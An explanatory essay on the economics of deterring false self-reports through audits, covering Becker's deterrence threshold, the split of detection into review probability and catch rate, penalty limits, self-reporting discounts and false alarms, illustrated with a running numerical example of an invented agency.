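# Deterring Misreporting by Audit: Review Probability, Catch Rate and the Records Behind Them

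## Reports, records and reviews: the parts of an audit system

An audit system is a set of rules by which an overseer selects some of the reports it receives and checks them against other evidence. Tax authorities, fisheries agencies, safety regulators and arms-control inspectorates all run such systems because they depend on people to report their own conduct. Audits catch some false reports and also give people who have yet to file an incentive to tell the truth. Economists and game theorists have spent some sixty years working out how strong that incentive has to be and how an overseer with a limited budget can provide it.

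### Why overseers rely on reports

The person who files a report usually knows the facts already, while the overseer has to pay to learn them. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, modeled this gap in an economy where only the owner knows how much he holds unless someone bears the cost of verifying it. The total cost of verifying every report is seldom small, even though verifying a single one may cost little.

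In fiscal year 2025 the IRS, the United States tax authority, processed 271.4 million returns and supplemental documents, of which almost 162.8 million were individual income tax returns. It closed 497,621 audits in the same year, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, a section of its annual data book. That comes to about one audit for every 545 documents, though an audit often concerns a return from an earlier year, so the ratio conveys only the scale of the problem. The agency accepts most returns as filed, and over the past decade the number of returns has grown while the resources for examining them have shrunk. Taxgirl (2026), a tax commentary site that drew on data from the Treasury's inspector general, gave counts that add up to about 387,000 audits of individuals begun in fiscal 2024 and 307,000 in fiscal 2025. (Those counts imply a fall of about a fifth; the article puts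 it at 30%.)

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) makes the same point about law enforcement in general. If deterrence were the only aim, an authority could raise the probability of conviction close to 1. But each increase requires more police, court staff and equipment, which may cost more than the harm they prevent.

When people report their own behavior, an authority saves the cost of tracking them down. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, note that such reports are common in law enforcement. Firms report on their own behavior under environmental and safety regulation, and people whose accidents injure others often tell the police themselves. People presumably do so because they fear harsher treatment if they keep quiet. The US statute on hazardous substances, for example, threatens fines or imprisonment for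 failing to report a release, apart from any penalty for the release itself.

This arrangement is weak because the person who knows the facts may profit from misstating them. A taxpayer who leaves income off a return pays less tax. A skipper who logs fewer fish than the boat caught can keep fishing after the quota has run out. A company that leaves a failed test out of its safety report puts off an expensive repair. In each case, the overseer sees only the document and not the income, the fish or the test.

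Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, described the simplest form of this situation, in which one player has promised to perform a duty and the other may occasionally check that he has done it. This description allows for the first player breaking his promise. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reports that arms-control officials and political scientists have often criticized analysts for assuming that a state might similarly break a treaty it has ratified. He answers that nobody can show that checking makes legal behavior the better choice without working out what the state would get by behaving illegally.

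### Misreports, records and reviews

A *misreport* is a report that its author knows to be false or slanted. A company that lists nine passed tests and omits the tenth, which failed, has filed a misreport even if every line of the report is true. A taxpayer who accidentally miscopies a figure has made an *honest error*. The threat of a fine can reduce such errors only by making people more careful.

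A *record* is evidence that someone keeps about the reported matter so that a reviewer can later compare the report with it. Examples include wage slips, fish buyers' receipts and printouts from test machines. Records from someone other than the reporter are especially useful. US employers and other third parties tell the IRS what they paid each person, on forms such as the W-2 and the 1099, and the agency matches these forms to tax returns. It closed 987,460 cases under this matching program in fiscal 2025, with $5.9 billion in additional assessments. According to the IRS, compliance is consistently higher where third parties also report the income, and higher still where they withhold tax from it too. Becker observed that currency has an advantage over checks in illegal dealings because it leaves no record of the transaction, and he took its unusual growth after 1929 as indirect evidence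 that illegal activity had grown.

A *review* is a check of one report against its records. IRS audits are reviews, and the agency conducts most of them by mail or face to face. Its matching of forms to returns is also a review, although the agency counts it separately from audits. Matching is cheap but covers only the income that third parties have reported.

The *review probability*, written r, is the chance that the overseer selects a given false report for review. It can differ from the share of all reports that the overseer reviews. For tax year 2021, the IRS examined 6.6% of individual taxpayers who reported total positive income of $10 million or more, 3.9% of those between $5 million and $10 million, and 0.9% of those between $1 million and $5 million. A taxpayer who knew only the average over these groups would misjudge their own chance of being examined. The chance can also differ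 within a group, because the IRS picks some returns at random and others by computerized screening, and an effective screen picks false returns more often than honest ones.

The *catch rate*, c, is the chance that a review of a false report finds and proves the falsehood. A reviewer who strongly suspects a falsehood but has no evidence has not caught it. Theorists often set c to 1 for simplicity, though actual reviewers miss some false reports. Kaplow and Shavell assume in their basic model that an examination settles with certainty whether a person committed the act, and von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, assumes that an inspector who inspects at the time of a violation always catches it. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that the overseer both selects a false report and proves it false, which is the product of r and c. Becker's central quantity, the share of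 offenses that end in conviction, corresponds to d, so it is not directly comparable to an audit rate.

Reviewers can also make the opposite error, a *false alarm*, by condemning an honest report. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the chance that a review of an honest report ends this way. Finding an honest mistake in a report is not a false alarm unless the reviewer calls the mistake a lie. In Avenhaus's model of arms-control verification, a false alarm leaves both the accused state and the inspectorate worse off. He also says that an inspector who accepts a higher false-alarm rate misses fewer violations.

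The *gain*, g, is the money a misreport brings its author. The *penalty*, also measured in money, is what the overseer imposes for a proven misreport beyond taking the gain back. It may be a fine, a suspended license or a prison term, and Becker converts all punishments into a monetary equivalent so that he can compare them. The *loss if caught*, F, is the penalty plus the gain repaid.

### Deterrence, detection and correction

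*Deterrence* means that someone who might have filed a false report weighs the risk and tells the truth instead. *Detection* means that someone files a false report and a review exposes it. *Correction* means that someone replaces the false figure with the true one and repairs the consequences, for instance by paying the missing tax or mending the machine. Reviewers can correct an error even if nobody lied. For example, the IRS checks returns for mathematical and clerical errors before it pays refunds, which catches innocent slips as well as deliberate ones.

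Writers on verification generally put deterrence first. Avenhaus's inspector wants to deter illegal activity and, if that fails, to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability. *Timely inspection and deterrence* deals with inspections that must find a violation within a critical time. It defines a violation as deterred when the inspected party expects to gain less from it than from behaving legally.

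An overseer that counts only the violations it detects can misjudge how well it deters them. Avenhaus recounts a 1997 complaint by Munich's city treasurer that ticket inspectors on the city's public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. A single inspector would have looked more profitable, because many passengers would have ridden without paying and the inspector would have collected many fines. If inspectors had checked everybody, everybody would have bought a ticket and there would have been no fines. The treasurer's comparison omitted the fares that people paid because they feared a check. Similarly, if an agency finds very few misreports, its reporters may be honest or its reviewers may be bad at catching them.

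### A worked example

The examples throughout use one invented agency and the same figures, to make the arithmetic of auditing easier to follow. The agency receives 1,000 reports a year. Anyone who files a misreport gains $10,000. If the agency catches the misreport, they repay the $10,000 and pay a $40,000 fine.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | | 1,000 |
| Gain from a misreport | g | $10,000 |
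| Loss if caught | F | $50,000 ($10,000 repaid plus a $40,000 fine) |
| Cost of one review | | $1,000 |
| Catch rate | c | 0.8 unless stated otherwise |
| Review probability | r | for the agency to choose |

The $50,000 loss includes the repayment, so a misreporter who gains $10,000 and gets caught ends up $40,000 worse off than an honest reporter. Counting the repayment twice or leaving it out is an easy mistake that changes every later result.

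Reviewing all 1,000 reports would cost the agency $1 million a year, and its reviewers would still miss one misreport in five. A budget of $100,000 pays for 100 reviews. If the agency picks those 100 at random, every report, true or false, has a review probability of 0.1.

The example is simpler than any real agency's position. Gains vary from one reporter to the next, and the overseer seldom knows them.

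### Expected value and randomized choice

The *expected value* of an uncertain prospect is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of losing $50,000 carries an expected loss of 0.1 × $50,000, or $5,000. Over many such cases, one person in ten loses the full $50,000 and the rest lose nothing, so the average loss is $5,000. A reporter's decision depends on the probability the reporter believes, which may differ from the true one.

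People do not all treat a gamble as equal to its average. Becker allowed for this by working with *utility*, the satisfaction that a person attaches to a sum of money. With the symbols defined above, the expected utility of a misreport is

d × U(g − F) + (1 − d) × U(g),

where U stands for utility. (Becker's own letters are p for d, f for F and Y for g.) A *risk-neutral* person cares only about the average amount of money. A *risk-averse* person would rather lose $5,000 for certain than face a one-in-ten chance of losing $50,000, and a person with a preference for risk would choose the gamble. Becker did not suppose that offenders have perfect knowledge or calculate at lightning speed. His assumption was that they commit an offense when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources.

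A *randomized choice* is a choice by lottery, with probabilities that the chooser sets. A lottery keeps reporters from predicting which reports will be reviewed. If the agency with money for 100 reviews instead examined the first 100 reports to arrive, reporters would soon learn to file their misreports late. Rasmusen (2005), in a textbook chapter on the subject, treats a randomized choice as a number from zero ("never") to one ("always"). The agency can set that number at 0.1 by drawing exactly 100 reports out of 1,000. It can also roll a ten-sided die for each report and review those that land on a chosen face, although the number of reviews then varies from year to year.

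Random checks are easier to plan than to carry out on a train. Avenhaus suggests that Munich's ticket inspectors did not cover their costs partly because their checks were not purely random. Passengers who never bought tickets often recognized the inspectors before they could begin checking.

Reporters may also randomize. A misreporting probability of 0.05 can describe one person who lies in one year out of twenty, or 1,000 people of whom 50 lie every year. An overseer who sees only the reports will find it hard to tell these two cases apart.

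### Where the theory came from

An audit differs from ordinary quality control, such as checking a batch of light bulbs for defects, because the inspected party may react by moving violations to where nobody checks. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) assumed that someone might tamper with the population under inspection to hide a violation. His inspector could examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic events that might be nuclear tests.

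Dresher's memorandum belongs to the early literature on inspection games, which are models in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is meeting an obligation it has an incentive to break. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first phase of this work to roughly 1961 through 1968, when it centered on a nuclear test ban. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces its later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The central idea in this literature is equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

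The economics of crime developed separately. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, describes Becker's essay as one of the first papers to apply economics to crime and law enforcement. Becker meant his analysis to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion. The inequality that compares the gain from an offense with the expected loss comes from this analysis.

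## How much detection it takes to deter a false report

An overseer can use Becker's inequality to set a detection target, because misreporting is no longer worthwhile once the expected loss is as large as the gain. In Becker's notation, p is the probability of detection, covering every step from discovery to conviction, and f is the loss if caught.

### The deterrence threshold

A risk-neutral reporter looks only at the average result. A misreporter keeps g if the agency fails to prove the falsehood and ends up with g − F if it succeeds, so the average is

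(1 − d) × g + d × (g − F) = g − d × F.

An honest report brings neither a gain nor a loss, so a misreport pays only when g is larger than d × F, or equivalently, when d is smaller than g/F. The ratio g/F is the *deterrence threshold*. In the running example it is $10,000/$50,000, or 0.2. At a one-in-five chance of losing $50,000, the expected loss equals the $10,000 gain from lying, and any higher chance makes honesty the better choice.

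The agency's $100,000 budget is far too small for this. It pays for 100 random reviews, which give a detection probability of 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. The expected loss from a misreport is then $4,000, leaving an average net gain of $6,000. To reach a detection probability of 0.2, the agency would need 250 reviews, which would cost $250,000.

Gains differ in practice, so a given detection probability deters some reporters but not others. If the fine stays at $40,000 and every proven misreporter also repays the gain, a detection probability of 0.08 deters people who would gain less than about $3,480. The cutoff rises to $10,000 at a probability of 0.2 and to $40,000 at 0.5.

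Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, argue for leaving some violators undeterred. They count a violator's gain as a benefit to society and subtract the harm. The last people an overseer deters would gain almost as much as the harm they would do, so deterring them achieves very little, while the extra enforcement still costs money. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, had already objected to counting offenders' gains as a benefit, and asked what evidence there was that society values the pleasure someone takes in arson. He also expected society to stop short of complete enforcement, but simply because enforcement is costly.

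### Attitudes to risk

The figure of 0.2 holds for someone who cares only about averages. For anyone else the threshold depends on utility. If W is the reporter's wealth after an honest report, the misreport stops paying when d reaches

[U(W + g) − U(W)] / [U(W + g) − U(W + g − F)].

The numerator is what a successful lie adds to utility, and the denominator is what getting caught takes away.

Suppose a reporter has $100,000 and is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of wealth, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A misreport leaves the reporter with $110,000 if undetected and $60,000 if detected. With money in thousands, an undetected misreport adds √110 − √100 = 0.488 to utility, and detection reduces it by √110 − √60 = 2.742. The detection probability needed to deter the misreport is therefore 0.488/2.742, or about 0.18, roughly a tenth lower than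 the 0.20 needed for a risk-neutral reporter.

Deterring someone who enjoys risk takes a higher probability of detection, about 0.25 by the same calculation if utility is the square of wealth. The table also gives the thresholds for a loss twice as large, $100,000.

| Attitude to risk | Utility of wealth w | Threshold if F = $50,000 | Threshold if F = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | √w | 0.178 | 0.067 |
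| Neutral | w | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Preferring | w² | 0.247 | 0.175 |

Doubling the loss from being caught halves the chance of detection needed to deter a risk-neutral reporter. It lowers the required chance by more than half for a risk-averse reporter and by much less than half for a risk-seeking one.

### Why large penalties look cheap

An agency that can set its own penalties can save on reviews by raising the fine, since reviewers cost money and a fine only transfers it. If F rises from $50,000 to $500,000, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and 25 reviews a year are enough. At $5 million, two or three would be enough.

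Becker argued that if offenders are risk-neutral, society loses least by lowering p arbitrarily close to zero and raising f to keep p × f unchanged. He thought the case even stronger if offenders are risk-averse, because a rare, heavy punishment deters them more than a common, light one with the same average. He also suggested that the saving explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to punish convicts harshly while catching few offenders, since cutting the police and lengthening sentences reduces public spending at once, with no obvious loss to offset it.

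Polinsky and Shavell agree with Becker about the risk-neutral case and add that the fine should then be as large as the offender can pay. They disagree with him about risk-averse offenders. Some people will offend whatever the penalty, and a very large fine that falls on only a few of them imposes a burden of risk, which they count as a social cost. With that cost included, the best fine is generally below the maximum.

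They still thought many actual penalties were too low. Most American parking fines were under $50, and the usual penalty for underpaying income tax was about 20% of the unpaid amount. They argued that doubling such fines and cutting enforcement would save money without changing deterrence. This seems right for modest penalties on people with ample means, but the argument gets much weaker as the penalties grow.

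### What limits the penalty

The agency cannot take more than a reporter has. If it can take at most $20,000, including the gain repaid, the threshold rises from 0.2 to $10,000/$20,000, or 0.5, and the agency would have to review 625 reports a year instead of 250. If it can take less than $10,000, even certain detection will not deter a false report, because the reporter keeps part of the gain.

Becker saw offenders' inability to pay as the main reason for imprisonment. Fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds the offender's resources, and he cited a study in which about half of those convicted of misdemeanors could not pay. He recommended installments so that more people could be fined. A reporter may also misreport a second time by hiding assets and claiming to be unable to pay. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that the best fine for this lie is the original fine divided by the chance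 that the authority checks the claim. If the original fine is $40,000 and the authority checks half of all such claims, the fine for the lie should be $80,000. That helps only if the hidden assets are large enough to pay it.

Employees raise the same difficulty, since the person who writes a company's report usually owns far less than the company. If the law fines only the employee, nobody pays the part of the fine that the employee cannot afford. Polinsky and Shavell would therefore impose the fine, or at least that part of it, on the employer. But an employer can threaten an employee only with lost pay or dismissal. Where that threat is too weak to stop a practice such as bid rigging, Polinsky and Shavell see a case for making the employee criminally liable.

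Heavy penalties can also lower the probability of detection. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, and Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders may try harder to avoid discovery. If doubling the penalty halves the share of false reports that end in a proven case, the expected penalty stays the same. Game theorists also object that an overseer who reacts to reporters' behavior may respond to larger penalties by inspecting less, leaving the amount of lying unchanged.

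Another reason for restraint is to keep penalties for small offenses below those for large ones. Stigler pointed out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offense *marginal deterrence*. Suppose that a company gains $10,000 by omitting one failed test from its safety report and $40,000 by inventing the whole series of tests. If either falsehood costs it $50,000 when proven, and the probability of detection is 0.2, the company breaks even on average by omitting the test but profits by $30,000 by inventing the series, so the penalty has to rise with the offense. When the worst offense already carries the heaviest penalty available, the overseer can maintain a gap only by lowering the penalties for lesser offenses, which will tempt some people who would otherwise have stayed honest.

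The case for maximum penalties is also weaker when one review can uncover several kinds of falsehood. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a tax auditor who may find various infractions in one return. Suppose that the worst misreport an agency receives gains the reporter $100,000 and that no reporter can pay more than $500,000. Deterring that misreport takes a detection probability of 0.2, and if the agency cannot tell beforehand which reports hide the worst falsehoods, it must apply that probability to all of them. A loss of $50,000 would then deter a $10,000 misreport, and raising that loss to $500,000 would not reduce the number of reviews needed.

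The last limit comes from false alarms, which punish honest reporters and weaken deterrence at the same time. An honest reporter has an expected loss of r × f × F, where f is now the false-alarm rate. What matters to someone thinking of lying is the extra risk, so the misreport pays while

g > r × (c − f) × F.

With a catch rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the agency needs a review probability of 0.2/0.75, or 267 reviews instead of the 250 it would need without false alarms. If everybody then reports honestly, its reviewers still condemn about 13 people a year, each of whom loses $50,000 if the agency treats them like real misreporters. With a loss of $500,000, the agency needs only 27 reviews and condemns one or two people a year. The average loss per honest reporter is about $667 under both policies, but a risk-averse person would much prefer the policy with the $50,000 loss.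 Polinsky and Shavell observe that honest people often far outnumber violators. Stigler also counted lost public confidence in the enforcers among the harms of convicting the innocent.

### Certainty and severity

People with experience of the courts often say that the chance of conviction matters more than the size of the punishment. Becker quoted one such remark from 1965: "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." He observed that none of the prominent theories of crime explained why.

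In his own model, raising p by 10% and raising f by 10% have the same effect on the average loss, so a risk-neutral offender responds equally to both. A risk-averse offender responds more to the punishment, as the table of thresholds shows. Only an offender who prefers risk responds more to the probability. If the common opinion is correct, then offenders must prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they face.

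Becker cited estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, who compared American states on seven felonies. States where punishment was more likely or more severe tended to have less crime, and the probability of punishment usually had a larger effect than its severity. These estimates are weak evidence. Becker acknowledged that the measured probabilities contained large errors. Also, the number of recorded offenses is the denominator of the probability, so a state that records its crimes more thoroughly will seem to have both more crime and a lower probability of punishment, even if its offenders behave like everyone else's.

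Later research reached a similar conclusion. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found much more consistent support for a deterrent effect from the certainty of punishment than from its severity. That support was mainly for the chance of apprehension, which is only the first part of Becker's p. Most of this research is about street crime, so it is at best a rough guide to how an accountant or a ship's captain would respond.

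Raising the probability of detection can deter more than raising the penalty, even if no one likes risk. Polinsky and Shavell note that the stigma of jail may come almost entirely with the first days of a sentence, and that people discount years far in the future, so a sentence twice as long seems less than twice as bad. Fines can work similarly. Suppose that a firm caught misreporting faces a $50,000 fine and loses another $50,000 from departing customers. Doubling the fine raises the total loss by only half, to $150,000, whereas doubling the detection probability doubles the expected loss. An overseer that sees reporters respond strongly to reviews and weakly to fines therefore cannot conclude that they like risk.

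### Discounts for reporters who correct themselves

Letting misreporters come forward is a gentler way to reduce the number of reviews needed than raising the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out the theory of self-reporting. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate it with a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection, so a violator who keeps quiet expects to pay $100. If the authority charges $99 to those who confess, violators will confess, and deterrence is almost as strong as before.

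In the running example, suppose that 200 of the 1,000 reporters file misreports and the agency reviews one report in ten. It catches about 16 of them and collects $800,000. Now suppose it allows anyone to correct a report for a total payment of $3,900, just under the expected loss of $4,000. If all 200 come forward, the agency collects $780,000 and has 200 corrected reports. It can then review one in ten of the remaining 800, which takes 80 reviews instead of 100 and saves $20,000. The offer has to close before reporters learn whom the agency has selected, or they would all wait to find out.

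Confession saves only a modest number of reviews, because the agency must keep checking the people who stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about speeding, where an officer still has to watch the road even if some drivers turn themselves in. Confession saves much more when investigators would otherwise have to search for the culprit, as with pollution. It also lets a company contain a toxic leak early. And it replaces a small chance of a large fine with a small payment that is certain, which risk-averse people prefer.

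At a detection probability of 0.08, however, people who confess for $3,900 keep $6,100 of their gain. If the agency demanded the full $10,000 instead, a risk-neutral misreporter would stay silent, because silence costs only $4,000 on average. A discount for confessing therefore cannot make up for a low expected penalty. If the detection probability were 0.25, the expected loss would be $12,500, and the agency could charge $12,400 for a correction. Confessing would then leave a misreporter $2,400 worse off than an honest reporter, so nobody would gain by lying first and confessing afterward.

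### Choosing how much to misreport

So far the reporter has had one possible lie, worth $10,000, but a taxpayer can usually choose how much to hide. *Income tax evasion* (Allingham and Sandmo, 1972) applied the economics of risk to this choice. Its taxpayer knows their true income, decides how much of it to declare, and pays a penalty on the undeclared part if the tax authority investigates. *The Theory of Tax Evasion* (Sandmo, 2005), a retrospective, compares the decision to choosing a portfolio, in which declared income is the safe asset and undeclared income is a risky one with a high return if the authority doesn't investigate.

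A taxpayer who hides one dollar of income saves the tax and risks the penalty on it. If the tax rate is t and the penalty rate is π, hiding the first dollar pays when t > d × π, that is, when d is below t/π. The threshold t/π is g/F calculated per dollar.

Risk aversion affects how many dollars the taxpayer hides, but it does not affect this condition, because the risk in hiding a single dollar is negligible. Suppose the risk-averse reporter with $100,000 from the earlier example faces a loss if caught of five times the gain, whatever the size of the lie. At a detection probability of 0.19, the $10,000 misreport no longer pays, since its threshold is 0.178, but smaller ones still do, and this person does best with a misreport that gains about $2,450. To deter the small misreports as well, the agency needs a detection probability of 0.2. An overseer that relies on its reporters' caution may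 therefore stop large misreports and still receive many small ones.

### Honesty at low audit rates

The most common objection to the model is that people are much more honest than it implies. Polinsky and Shavell report that the United States audited 1.7% of individual tax returns in 1995 and usually charged a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax. Someone who underpaid by a dollar could therefore expect to pay back about two cents. The threshold is $1.00/$1.20, or 0.83, almost fifty times the audit rate. Even with a penalty equal to the unpaid tax, it would be 0.5. Under the model, nearly everyone who could hide income would have hidden some.

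*Rank Dependent Utility, Tax Evasion and Labor Supply* (Eide, von Simson and Strøm, 2010) describes it as a puzzle that taxpayers in empirical studies cheat less than the Allingham-Sandmo model predicts for people who maximize expected utility. Greater risk aversion does not explain the gap, because in the model even a very cautious person would hide the first few dollars.

One reply is that the audit rate is the wrong number for the model. Where employers and banks send the authority their own records, the authority's chance of discovering a false report is far higher than the share of returns it audits, and taxpayers may also overestimate the risk. This reply changes the value of d but not Becker's reasoning.

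A second reply replaces expected utility with another theory of choice. In *rank-dependent utility*, which Eide and colleagues examine, the weight people give a result depends partly on how it ranks among the possible results, so an unlikely disaster can get more weight than its probability. This could well help where the gap is small. In the running example, a reporter who treats a detection probability of 0.08 as 0.2 will stay honest. But a taxpayer would have to treat 1.7% as 83%, and it is hard to believe that many people distort a probability that much.

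The third reply is that lying has costs other than the penalty. Eide and colleagues mention ethical norms and social stigma, and Polinsky and Shavell describe how people feel guilty when they break a moral rule and dislike the disapproval of others who find out. If m is the sum of money that would just compensate someone for these feelings, a misreport pays only while

g > d × F + m.

At a detection probability of 0.08, the expected loss is $4,000, so an m of $6,000 is enough to keep a reporter honest. If most of the guilt comes from telling any lie, m also explains why many people hide nothing, since hiding a few dollars is not worth the guilt. *An evasive topic* (2012), a later review of tax evasion theory, pays particular attention to this decision of whether to evade at all. However, nobody observes m directly. Inferring it from people's honesty and then using it to explain that honesty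 is circular, so the argument needs separate evidence of how people feel about lying.

Norms and third-party records probably both contribute. Either one changes how many reporters have only money at stake and can be caught only by a review, but g/F is still the right target for those reporters. Suppose that 900 of the agency's 1,000 reporters would be honest without any reviews and the other 100 follow Becker's inequality exactly. Raising the detection probability from 0.08 to just over 0.2 takes about 150 more reviews, which cost $150,000, and prevents 100 misreports. That is about $1,500 per misreport prevented, compared with the $10,000 each misreporter would have gained.

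## Splitting detection into being reviewed and being caught

The threshold of 0.2 is a target for the detection probability, which the agency cannot set directly. It can only decide how many reports to review and how thoroughly. The detection probability may be low because the agency reviews too few reports or because its reviews miss too much, and hiring more reviewers fixes only the first problem.

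### Two conditional probabilities

The formula d = r × c describes false reports only. Written as conditional probabilities, with the vertical bar meaning "given that," it is

P(selected and proved | false) = P(selected | false) × P(proved | selected and false).

If 50 reports are false and the agency selects 10 of them and proves 8, then r is 10/50, c is 8/10 and their product, d, is 8/50, or 0.16. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds even if selection and proof are related, as long as c is the catch rate among the false reports the agency selects. An agency that picks out clumsy falsehoods will have a higher catch rate than one that selects at random, so its rate would be too high for random reviews.

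Inspectors of nuclear material divide detection the same way. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the "selection probability" that an inspector measures a tampered item from the "identification probability" that the measurement reveals the tampering. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) also uses two probabilities in its model of crime, multiplying the chance of an inspection by the chance that it catches a violator.

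The chance of review may depend on what a report claims, as in the IRS's audits of high earners, and the overall audit rate is then a poor substitute for r. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, a 2025 experiment on dishonesty, people drew a number from one to six and reported it for money. Higher reports paid more, but the audit probability also rose, from 0.1 for a reported one to 0.6 for a reported six. If all six numbers were equally common and everyone told the truth, the average audit rate would be 0.35, but anyone who falsely reported a six faced a probability of 0.6. The catch rate can also differ between false reports that look identical. When someone reported a six, an audit led to punishment with probability 0.833 if they had drawn a one, but only 0.167 if they had drawn a five, so the overall risk of punishment was 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

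*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) generalizes this with a separate audit probability for each kind of report. Suppose 100 of the agency's 1,000 reports claim an exemption, and the agency reviews 50 of those and 50 of the other 900. It reviews one report in ten overall, but r is 0.5 for a false claim of exemption and about 0.06 for any other falsehood.

The catch rate is also a product, because a reviewer has to notice a falsehood and then prove it. Reviewers who notice 90% of falsehoods and prove eight out of nine of those have a catch rate of 0.8. If they notice just as many but can prove only four out of nine, the rate falls to 0.4. Sanchirico (2018; first published in 2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, uses "detection" for the whole sequence of investigation, prosecution and liability. He objects that theories of law enforcement focus too much on how investigators uncover evidence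 and too little on how violators hide it. A company that shreds the printout of a failed test lowers the catch rate, c, without changing the review probability, r.

### The ceiling on detection

Since d has to reach g/F, the review probability has to reach (g/F)/c. The lower the catch rate, the more reviews the agency needs.

| Catch rate (c) | Review probability needed | Reviews a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
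| 1.0 | 0.20 | 200 | $200,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 250 | $250,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 334 | $334,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 500 | $500,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | Impossible | | |

The detection probability cannot exceed the catch rate. Even if the agency spent $1 million to review every report, a misreporter facing a catch rate of 0.1 would expect to lose only $5,000 while gaining $10,000. No review rate deters this misreport if the catch rate c is below 0.2.

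Kolokoltsov and colleagues state the same limit as a condition on their model: an inspected violator must expect to lose more in fines than they gain from the chance of escaping. In the running example, c × $40,000 must exceed (1 − c) × $10,000, so c must be above 0.2. They note that game theorists very often impose this condition so that inspection works. That is reasonable in a model, but an actual overseer has to find out whether its reviews are good enough to meet the condition.

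Financial auditors also separate the two kinds of failure. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the board that oversees audits of US public companies, distinguishes *sampling risk* from *nonsampling risk*. Sampling risk is the chance that the examined items don't represent the whole, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong. An auditor may check every transaction and still miss a misstatement by choosing an unsuitable procedure or failing to recognize what a document shows. According to the version in force until December 15, 2026, good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. This is more plausible for careless mistakes than for falsehoods designed to pass the usual checks.

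Some models use a single figure for detection. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which deals with one party's incentive to mislead another that may audit it, combines the chance of an audit with the chance of failing it. One figure is enough to calculate whether lying is worthwhile, but an overseer needs both to know what to fix. Suppose one agency reviews 10% of the false reports it receives and catches 80% of those, while another reviews 80% and catches 10%. Both have a detection probability of 0.08. The first can raise it to 0.2 by reviewing more reports, but the second would reach only 0.1 even if it reviewed them all.

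### More reviews or better ones

A 10% increase in r raises d as much as a 10% increase in c, so the choice between them depends on cost. If the agency conducts 100 reviews with a catch rate of 0.8, ten more would cost $10,000 and raise the detection probability from 0.08 to 0.088. Raising the catch rate to 0.88 would have the same effect, and would be cheaper if it added less than $100 to the cost of each of the 100 reviews.

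An agency that selects at random can therefore compare different kinds of review by their catch rate per dollar. Suppose a shorter review costs $400 and catches 40% of false reports. The agency would need 500 of them, for a total of $200,000 instead of $250,000. A $100 desk check that caught 15% would have an even higher catch rate per dollar, but no number of desk checks could deter a $10,000 misreport, because 0.15 is below the threshold.

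How much effort to put into each review depends on how many false reports a shorter review would catch. Kolokoltsov and colleagues report a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector who watches two parties. The inspector should divide the time between them if each extra hour spent on one party adds less to the chance of detection than the hour before, but should spend it all on one party, chosen at random, if each extra hour adds more. With the agency's budget of $100,000, half-length reviews at $500 each would raise the detection probability from 0.08 to 0.12 if they caught 60% of the false reports reviewed, but would lower it to 0.06 if they caught only 30%.

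Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, favor better reviews over more auditors. In their example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls (safeguards such as limits on access to personal records). If an inspected control is deficient, the auditor detects the deficiency with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a deficient control in one audit is therefore 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32. They recommend raising the catch rate through automated checks, which cost almost nothing to repeat, or aiming inspections at the controls most likely to be deficient.

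The numbers give only weak support for concentrating on the catch rate. Perfect inspections would raise the probability of detection from 0.32 to only 0.40, and inspecting two more controls at the current catch rate would raise it by the same amount. Automation could help much more by covering all 20 controls, which would raise the probability to 0.8 even if the catch rate stayed the same.

### What false alarms change

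With false alarms, deterrence requires g ≤ r × (c − f) × F, and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 raises the number of reviews needed from 250 to 267. Even if every report is reviewed, c − f, rather than c alone, must be at least 0.2. A reviewer who condemned reports by tossing a coin would penalize half of the reviewed falsehoods but also half of the reviewed true reports, so the audit would give nobody a reason to tell the truth.

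Suppose a looser standard of proof raises c from 0.8 to 0.9 but also raises f from 0.05 to 0.20. The difference c − f falls from 0.75 to 0.70, so the agency needs 286 reviews a year instead of 267. If everybody reports honestly, reviewers find about 57 people a year guilty of misreporting instead of 13.

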